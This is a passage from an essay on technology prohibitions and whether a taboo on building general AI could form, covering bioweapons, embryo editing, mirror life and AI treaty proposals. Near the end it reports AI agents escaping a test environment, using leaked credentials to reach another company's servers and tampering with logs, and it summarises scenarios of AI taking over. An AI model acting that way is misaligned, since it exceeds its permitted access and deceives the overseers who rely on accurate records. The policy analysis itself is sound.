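The earlier the stage at which a ban applies, the harder it is to check. A nuclear explosion happens at a definite moment, and other countries can detect it. Stockpiles take up space, and inspectors can visit them. But development is a long series of experiments and designs, most of which look like permitted work. A laboratory making an anthrax vaccine may grow the same bacterium as one making a weapon. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama points out in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* that dangerous biology, unlike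 nuclear weapons, does not require a large facility.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a taboo to grow. In Tannenwald's account, the nuclear taboo grew partly through repeated non-use, which everyone could see. If nobody develops a forbidden technology for a year, the restraint goes unnoticed, and outsiders can't be sure it happened. People also condemn a forbidden act more readily when it has victims, and a half-finished program usually has none.

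A ban on developing a technology may be easier to agree on than a ban on using it, even though it is harder to enforce. If nobody has built the technology yet, no army has trained with it and no industry depends on it. The Hague delegates of 1899 gave up gas shells easily for that reason.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, is the main attempt to forbid states from developing a weapon. According to CISSM (2019), a security research center at the University of Maryland, it bans the development, production, testing and transfer of biological weapons and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. The ban does not mention research, and whether laboratory work is legal depends largely on its purpose. Members may keep germs and toxins for medicine or protection, in amounts that suit those purposes.

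The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheats and might expose commercial and defense secrets.

The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers doubted that they were much use to a country with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons too but judged differently. Soon after signing the convention, they expanded their biological weapons program and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat's staff included between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly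 pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Outsiders had one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The scale of the program became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected in October 1989. The program he described was ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more details.

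That April, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia ordered an end to the offensive work. Historians quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* say officials did not obey him. More than half of Biopreparat's scientists left after the Soviet Union broke up, so the collapse of the state that paid them probably did more to shrink the program than the convention had.

A payoff-based model can explain this case. The convention had been in force for over 14 years when Pasechnik defected. In the running example of the repeated game, let each period last a year, with R = 3 and P = 1. If a breach goes unanswered for 14 periods, even a very patient government, with a discount factor of 0.97, will comply only if T is below about 6.8. Even then, Britain and the United States responded mildly, pressing Soviet leaders in private without rebuilding their own germ arsenals.

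Soviet leaders clearly had not internalized the ban, but they hid the program, so they must have expected others to object. Alibek later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too, until he toured former American weapons sites in late 1991 and found no sign of a program. Without inspections, members cannot easily prove that they are complying, and a member that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat as well.

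American and British restraint is harder to classify. Neither country restarted its germ weapons program after learning of the Soviet one, but officials would have made that choice whether they thought the weapons were wrong or useless.

### Cloned and edited humans

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Later that year, UNESCO's member states declared that nobody should clone human beings for reproduction, and dozens of countries have since outlawed the practice. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a nonbinding declaration because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody else has shown that a human clone exists.

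This record is less impressive than it looks, because few people had much to gain from breaking the rule. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so the procedure was far too dangerous for women and children, and most infertile couples had other ways to have a baby. Researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is now a weaker explanation for the absence of human cloning. People probably both find human cloning abhorrent and see no point in it, and nothing has yet happened that would show which reason matters more.

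Heritable genome editing has attracted much more interest. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Doctors already treat patients after birth with CRISPR, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA, but gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an entrepreneur's estimate that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

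Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but let scientists edit embryos in a dish. This is closer to a ban on use than a ban on development, because the permitted research makes the forbidden act steadily easier. The American rule is indirect. For about a decade, Congress has used a provision of some 100 words in its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical studies of edited embryos. The provision lapses if Congress fails to renew it.

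In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited. He made the claim at an international summit on genome editing and said he had wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The medical case was weak, since doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from infecting his child.

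Other scientists condemned the experiment as premature, reckless and unethical, according to BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*. His university fired him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none made the plans public, so the condemnation and punishment came only after the girls were born.

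The word "premature" suggests that a later experiment might be acceptable. The organizers of the 2023 summit on genome editing likewise said that nobody had established the safety of heritable editing and that society had not finished debating it. These are reasons to wait, and the first weakens as the technique improves. The public doesn't seem to hold a taboo either. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries favored gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers depend heavily on the question.

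In Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*, the law professor Henry Greely judges that national and international bodies' guidance on embryo editing has largely held. But until recently, few companies wanted to challenge it. A biologist who had studied embryo editing for six years told Undark that he had seen no commercial push toward clinical use until several startups appeared in 2025.

One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and within the law. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. A rival, Preventive, has reportedly considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates, which would let it avoid the American rule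 without having to overturn it.

Very few couples need heritable editing for medical reasons, because most of those at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are almost certain to pass the disease to every embryo. Max Berry, a biotech founder, concluded in a 2025 talk that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, such as taller or smarter children. Experts doubt that it would work for a trait as complex as intelligence. If it did, the incentive to use it would be far larger than the one He Jiankui had, and parents who disliked the idea might feel they had to follow the others. One advocate, who hopes that more intelligent children could help humanity survive AI, weighs the prohibition against a larger danger,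 much as General Marshall weighed the ban on gas against the lives of his soldiers.

Scientists have responded by asking for more time. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) records that three gene-therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 and repeated the call that November, after reports of the new companies. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, asks for a temporary moratorium but welcomes new laboratory work on human embryos at Columbia University. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also want a moratorium of at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need and doubts about safety and ethics. The argument from need is more durable than the one from safety, but it would persuade few parents who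 wanted a smarter child.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. In natural life, the amino acids that make up proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars are right-handed. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made such an organism, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but a laboratory might eventually build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might fail to recognize it, and it could then spread among people, animals and crops.

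In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. Two of them write in Think Global Health, an online magazine, that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology. They expected it to become possible in 10 to 30 years. Scientists who give up their own research goal are more convincing than people who never shared it, but these scientists had less to give up than it may seem. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. The main one is making mirror molecules for drugs cheaply, and chemists could probably make enough of those without mirror bacteria.

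Institutions quickly took up the warning. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a statement signed at a biotechnology conference in 2025 repeated it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The United States went further in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) denies federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not stop privately funded work, and new legislation would be needed to do so. It also generally does not restrict purely computational research.

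Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist quoted in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also thinks that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells and that drug-resistant natural germs pose a greater threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that other researchers question calls for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. The signatories invited such objections and made their position depend on the evidence. This is good scientific practice, but it means their restraint comes from a judgment about consequences and could change if that judgment changes.

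Those who want a ban disagree about where it should begin. Some would forbid making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Others think it would be a useful tool and still far from a living organism. Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva science foundation, argues in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for clear, narrow red lines. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would then put the world at risk.

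Both arguments are sound, but they support different answers about where a ban should begin. A ban on finished mirror organisms is clear but lets a laboratory legally complete every step except the last. A ban on earlier steps leaves more time to react, but it forbids some useful work and gives scientists more to argue about. One proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not a whole genome. This rule, like the limit on computing power in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, depends on a quantity that inspectors can measure rather than on the purpose of the work.

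*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help contain an escape, but it would come too late to prevent a violation of a ban on making mirror life, because there is no organism to detect until someone has made one.

### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

People have also held back technologies outside biology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb designed by the physicist Edward Teller with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Maas argues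 that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that were planned but never built.

A long list of abandoned projects is weak evidence that people can resist good ones, because engineers drop bad ideas all the time and many of these projects were bad investments. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and it is hard to think of a target that needed Teller's bomb.

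Maas accepts that in some cases people gave up because a technology looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he finds a few in which concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure seems to have mattered. He warns against assuming that any state that holds back would have raced to develop the technology if it had looked feasible. The warning is fair, but it leaves open how many cases remain after excluding the technologies that looked like bad investments.

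The abandoned nuclear programs are the most useful cases on the list, because nuclear weapons work and other states went on to build them. But much of the restraint came from outside incentives. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under heavy pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them. The table applies the same test to the biological cases, starting with how much anyone stood to gain.

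| Case | Incentive to build | Who held back | Internalized? | Real test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for the United States, high in Soviet eyes | The United States, Britain and many others | Not by Soviet leaders, unclear elsewhere | Yes, and the Soviet Union broke the ban |
| Human cloning | Weak | Nearly all scientists and clinics | Probably | Hardly any |
| Heritable editing | Small for disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Nearly all scientists and clinics | Partly, since many object only to doing it now | One breach in 2018, and a commercial test is beginning |
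| Mirror life | Weak | Some of the scientists best able to build it | Too early to tell | No, since nobody can build it yet |
| Abandoned nuclear programs | Strong for some states | Most states that considered a bomb | Varies, with outside pressure often decisive | Yes, in several countries |

Maas also finds that holding back without an agreement was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the idea. Mirror bacteria meet the first of these conditions well, and embryo editing less well, because fertility clinics already have the customers and much of the equipment. Maas finds all these conditions weaker or absent in AI, where a developer can sell each new system and spend the money on building the next.

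## Whether a taboo on building general AI could form

General AI lacks most of the conditions that made other technologies easy to give up. That does not rule out a taboo, because the one on nuclear weapons also formed in unpromising conditions, against the wishes of the most powerful state in the world. Judging by how the nuclear and chemical taboos grew, the case that people could come to abhor the building of general AI rests on five premises:

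1. A bright line can separate building general AI from work that stays permitted.
2. People can come to see crossing that line as wrong in itself, beyond being risky, without first living through a disaster like Hiroshima.
3. Credible campaigners and governments will take up the cause.
4. Acts of restraint will accumulate until everyone expects them.
5. All this can happen before somebody builds general AI.

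The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thought each one 80 percent likely, given the ones above it, would put the chance of a taboo forming at only about one in three.

### Drawing the line

Scher and colleagues try to draw a line in their draft treaty of November 2025. They define superintelligence as any AI whose thinking is so far above the human level that it could successfully plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition captures what people fear, but inspectors could not use it, because nobody can safely test whether a system meets it or reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they settle for limiting computing power because they can measure it.

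The draft limits new training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. It treats anyone who exceeds these limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to prove the size of a training run. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the legality of laboratory work depends largely on its purpose, which is much harder to establish.

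However, people are unlikely to feel moral outrage over a breach of a numerical limit. One of the draft's precedents is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap was useful, but hardly anyone sees a moral difference between a test of 149 kilotons and one of 151. A defender of the draft could answer that the law on drunk driving also relies on an arbitrary number. People despise drunk driving, and the legal limit on blood alcohol only helps the police decide who is guilty of it.

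That answer is reasonable, but it works only if people agree that a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a step toward superintelligence. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about twice that much compute, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit.

The line would also have to move, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods. It also lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree. Officials may need this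 power, but people will find it hard to feel strongly about a line that can change from one month to the next.

The same body could let some projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, exceed the limit. These exceptions would make the ban easier to accept, but the body would then have to judge what each project is for, which a numerical limit was meant to avoid.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, doubt that AI has any natural boundary. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can tell a civilian program from a military one. AI has no separate peaceful mode, and a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what governments do with AI, much as Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Their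 objection is stronger against a rule that separates good AI from bad than against the draft's limit, which forbids large training runs whatever their purpose. That limit would also forbid some useful systems, as Scher and colleagues admit.

Another group of critics thinks there is nothing definite to forbid. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that mythological language about rogue minds misdirects public concern and misleads regulators. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called "intelligence" a suitcase word because it holds many unrelated mental processes, and Sinha thinks AI likewise has no single technical essence. A limit on computing power does not require a definition of intelligence, and the draft defines superintelligence by what it could do, whether or not it has anything like a mind. But the criticism matters more for a taboo than for a law, because a taboo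 needs the public to share an idea of what it is supposed to abhor, while a regulator can work with a technical definition.

That idea became more confused in September 2026, when President Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). World leaders who spoke after him still said "artificial intelligence". If the new name caught on for every AI system, a call to ban superintelligence would sound like a call to ban chatbots. In the 1950s, Dulles attacked the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a "false distinction". Trump's new name could blur the line between superintelligence and other AI even if he didn't intend it to.

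### Wrong as well as risky

If somebody proved that a superintelligent system would be safe and stay under human control, people who objected to building it because of the risk would drop their objection. Anyone who still objected would hold something closer to a taboo.

By this test, the best-known public appeal against superintelligence is mostly about risk. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* quotes the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's appeal of October 2025, which would keep a ban in place until most scientists agree that the work is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition concerns danger, but the requirement for public support would let people refuse even a safe system.

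The institute also cited its own poll of Americans. Only 5 percent favored rapid, unregulated development of advanced AI, and 73 percent supported "robust" regulation. About 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable. Almost anyone can favor robust regulation, and the word "until" turns a question about prohibition into one about safety. Given this wording, and because the institute campaigns for the ban, the poll is only weak evidence that Americans think building superintelligence is wrong in itself, though it is fair evidence that they are uneasy. As with the surveys on nuclear strikes, a better test would mention a drawback, such as letting China get there first, and measure how many people changed their minds.

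Some opponents do give reasons that would still hold if the AI were proved safe. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while building superintelligence would mean handing control of the most powerful weapon ever made to the weapon itself. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines". He was speaking about killer robots, but "never" would rule out even machines that passed a safety test. Anyone who believes that humans should govern themselves could likewise object to a superintelligence that governed them well.

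Imposing a risk on others can also be morally wrong, whatever the outcome. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done wrong even if it does not fire. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and those exposed to it have not agreed to it. The protests against nuclear testing drew on a similar feeling, since parents had not agreed to strontium-90 in their children's milk. But the objection weakens as the risk falls, which gives developers a way to answer it.

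Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, sees a flaw in any ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove it safe without building it first. Ball expects that governments would have to set up an official institution to build it. This would concentrate the technology in the hands of those who already have armies and police, which he calls the worst possible way to build it.

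Scher and colleagues can answer part of this. Before lifting the ban, they would want researchers to have solved problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) for years in a row. Scientists could build much of that record on weaker systems. But Scher and colleagues also suggest, as a condition, a development project under global monitoring, so Ball has described the end of their plan fairly accurately. If people knew that an approved laboratory would one day build what the ban forbids, they would probably come to see the ban as a rule about who may build it and when. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rule of this kind, and few people mistake it for a taboo on owning nuclear weapons.

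### Doing without a Hiroshima

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects states to leave general AI without strict controls because it does no visible violence. She classes it as an information technology, along with the internet, radio and industrial automation. States have written binding treaties and sent inspectors to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They have produced mainly UN expert group reports and nonbinding confidence-building measures for the internet, and nothing for automation. In her account, harms that people cannot see or touch give leaders little reason to act quickly, especially when controls would mean giving up a national advantage.

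Her categories are rather loose. The international rules on radio frequencies are a binding treaty, while governments have so far produced only a political declaration on autonomous weapons, which she puts among the violent technologies. Still, the pattern is plausible. Klyman and Piliero also note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths and that governments built the nuclear rules in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

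The history of the taboos is more encouraging, because a prohibition can come before a catastrophe. Governments condemned gas shells and human cloning before either existed. Scher and colleagues add the international ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments adopted before such weapons became common. Even the nuclear taboo, which formed years after Hiroshima, grew largely out of fear of fallout.

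In each of these early cases, though, governments gave up little, and people could easily picture the harm, such as choking or going blind. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to make the dangers of AI as easy to imagine. They sort ways AI might kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. In one story, robotics companies grow strong enough to fight their own governments, and one of them releases a deadly pathogen. In another, no one intends harm, but machines gradually take over the economy and the farmland, and people starve.

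Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories because they think prevention requires common knowledge, meaning that people must know that others also take the danger seriously. Without it, raising the subject can seem "fantastical or aberrant". This is the reverse of a taboo on building, since the embarrassment falls on those who warn. The stories may help change this, but they also suggest remedies other than a ban on general AI, such as stricter control of pathogens or of military drones, and a reader could prefer those instead.

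Real incidents may persuade more people than stories. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel then warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. However, nobody died in the incident, and there were no pictures of victims.

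Governments can also draw the opposite lesson from a frightening system. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes how the American government then arranged voluntary reviews of new models before release, and later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and from Fable 5, a scaled-back version. Officials treated the models as weapons to keep from other countries, much as Truman's government treated the bomb. Anyone trying to stigmatize general AI has to persuade people that it would be enormously powerful, but that power also attracts governments to it.

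Andrea Miotti, who founded the nonprofit ControlAI, tries to avoid the problem by arguing that nobody would control a superintelligence, so there is nothing to gain by building one. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

Hostility to AI could also grow from more ordinary harms. People who lose their jobs to it, or find faked sexual images of themselves online, have reason to despise the industry whatever they think about extinction. Fallout similarly helped build the nuclear taboo by making a distant danger part of daily life. But people would direct this anger at the AI systems they already use, which the draft treaty would leave in place.

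### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Much of this reasoning draws on the history of the nuclear bomb, and scholars disagree about whether it should. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They cover the early history of the bomb, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with countless uses, that private companies lead its development, and that the world does not agree about AI's dangers as it did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

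Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are quite different. It gives scholars a vocabulary for deterrence and stability and a warning about plans that failed, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In the years after 1944, governments seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, an idea that would normally have sounded naive. The best-known version, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. According to one work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

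This is a good defense of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it gives less support for a forecast because there has been only one nuclear age, a limitation that some of the reviewed works warn about. Researchers have also mostly borrowed the methods of nuclear control, such as inspections and limits on key materials, and have written less about the revulsion that a taboo would need.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, make three objections to treating AI like nuclear technology. AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, since smugglers move chips and better methods reduce the need for them. Its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude atomic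 bomb changes a country's position.

The lack of a scarce ingredient makes a ban harder to enforce, but a taboo can form without one. Poison has always been easy to get, and the taboo on it is ancient. The breadth of AI's uses is a more serious obstacle. Few people in 1955 relied on nuclear weapons at work, so most could condemn them without giving up anything useful. And because AI's value rises gradually, it is hard to say when a country has crossed from ordinary AI to the forbidden kind. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception and give its first builder a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If it is an exception, it is a better candidate for a taboo than general AI, which would arrive as one more improvement on systems already in use.

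The comparison may also do harm. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research center CISAC, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. Campaigners have tried other precedents. In *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) points to the ozone hole, which stopped growing after the world acted together. But the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so its success owes at least as much to incentives as to moral conviction. Miotti discusses tobacco in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode. Tobacco is a more hopeful example in one respect, because smoking lost its respectability despite being common and profitable. But that took decades, and shops still sell cigarettes.

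### Who supports a ban

Campaigners have built a broad coalition. According to Browne, the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures signed the 2025 statement. The signatories Miotti lists include Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their political differences make the coalition harder to dismiss as a faction. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have also warned of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

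Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence domestically and then persuade other countries to join the ban. A norm can start this way, with the governments that have the least to lose. But to spread through persuasion, it eventually needs support from the states whose absence would defeat its purpose. For AI, those are the United States and China.

Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear AI to those who he said had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. Borenstein notes that the UN climate report he had in mind made no such prediction. Trump sounded less certain two months later, in November, when he met Xi Jinping and said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by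 jacquesthibs (2026), reports this remark, and its title also quotes Trump as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." His treasury secretary said the two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This is similar to Guterres's idea that some decisions must stay with people, but it is far from a ban on building AI.

China's government talks about the dangers of AI more readily, but it rejects slowing down. In September 2026 its minister of state security described six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). When American executives called for a slowdown that weekend, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only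 hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*). The next day he said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*).

Other Chinese statements vary in tone, but their common position is that AI must stay under control while China keeps building it. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. On December 2 Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

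This is somewhat surprising, because China trails the United States in AI and so might gain from making the leader's project disreputable. The Soviet Union promoted a ban on the bomb in 1950 because it depended on the bomb less than the United States did. One explanation for the difference is that a halt in AI development would freeze the American lead, whereas a ban on using the bomb would have removed an American advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued in the same call for a slowdown that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger the United States, which probably made China less receptive. Scher and colleagues, however, list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, so each government could apparently see the same halt as favoring the other.

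Supporters of a ban can reply that the nuclear taboo formed even though the United States resisted it for years. But the United States could accept that taboo because it kept its bombs. A taboo on building general AI would leave the resisting governments with only the weaker systems they already had.

### What else people think is right

A new norm has to compete with moral ideas that people already hold, and the most powerful of these is the duty to defend one's country. Sinha quotes Trump's version, "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A leader who believes this will see restraint as a betrayal of the nation. Campaigners would then be asking the leader to put a prohibition ahead of the people the leader is sworn to protect, as opponents of General Marshall's proposal to use gas did in 1945.

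Many people also regard scientific discovery as good in itself. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, speaking at the UN Security Council in September 2026, described a molecular machine that Anthropic had found and that might lead to new gene therapies. Even Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Scientists who renounced general AI would give up far more than those who renounced mirror bacteria, which were a curiosity. General AI might be the most useful research tool ever made, and patients would be among those asked to wait for its benefits.

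The idea gaining the most support in 2026 was that developers should keep building, but more slowly. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. That month six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In September Guterres spoke of "responsible pacing".

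The heads of the leading companies have adopted versions of the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

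Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. It is hard to say whether this helps or hurts the prospects of a taboo. Placing the burden of proof on the builder is a feature of taboos, and few industries have asked for it. But a builder can meet this burden, and the proposed limits are meant to be passed one after another, whereas a taboo would need a single fixed limit.

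The employees' letter is ambiguous for the same reason. So many people rarely warn about their own industry, and their warning carries weight because they know the work. But most of them presumably kept their jobs, and people rarely stay in work they consider wrong in itself. Some may have stayed to try to make the work safer. Sinha mentions one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned publicly and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Frequent resignations like his, along with talented graduates avoiding the field out of shame, would be better evidence of stigma than more signatures.

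Scher and colleagues propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building, and hope that these modest steps will lead to larger ones. Arms control has often worked that way, but it can also stop halfway. The 1963 test ban ended the fallout that had alarmed many parents, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A successful slowdown of AI development might likewise remove the fears that could have supported a ban.

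### Which precedents are accumulating

Repeated non-use of nuclear weapons strengthened the taboo against using them, but AI developers keep releasing powerful models. Each release that doesn't cause a disaster makes the next one seem more normal, and stopping would now break with custom.

The clearest recent act of restraint was Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos, though by June the company had offered the public a scaled-back version. Anthropic had already built Mythos when it made that decision, so it is a precedent for restraint in releasing AI, not in building it. The nuclear taboo covers only the use of weapons, so it did not require anyone to stop building them. A taboo on building general AI would require people to stop earlier, when outsiders normally have nothing to observe.

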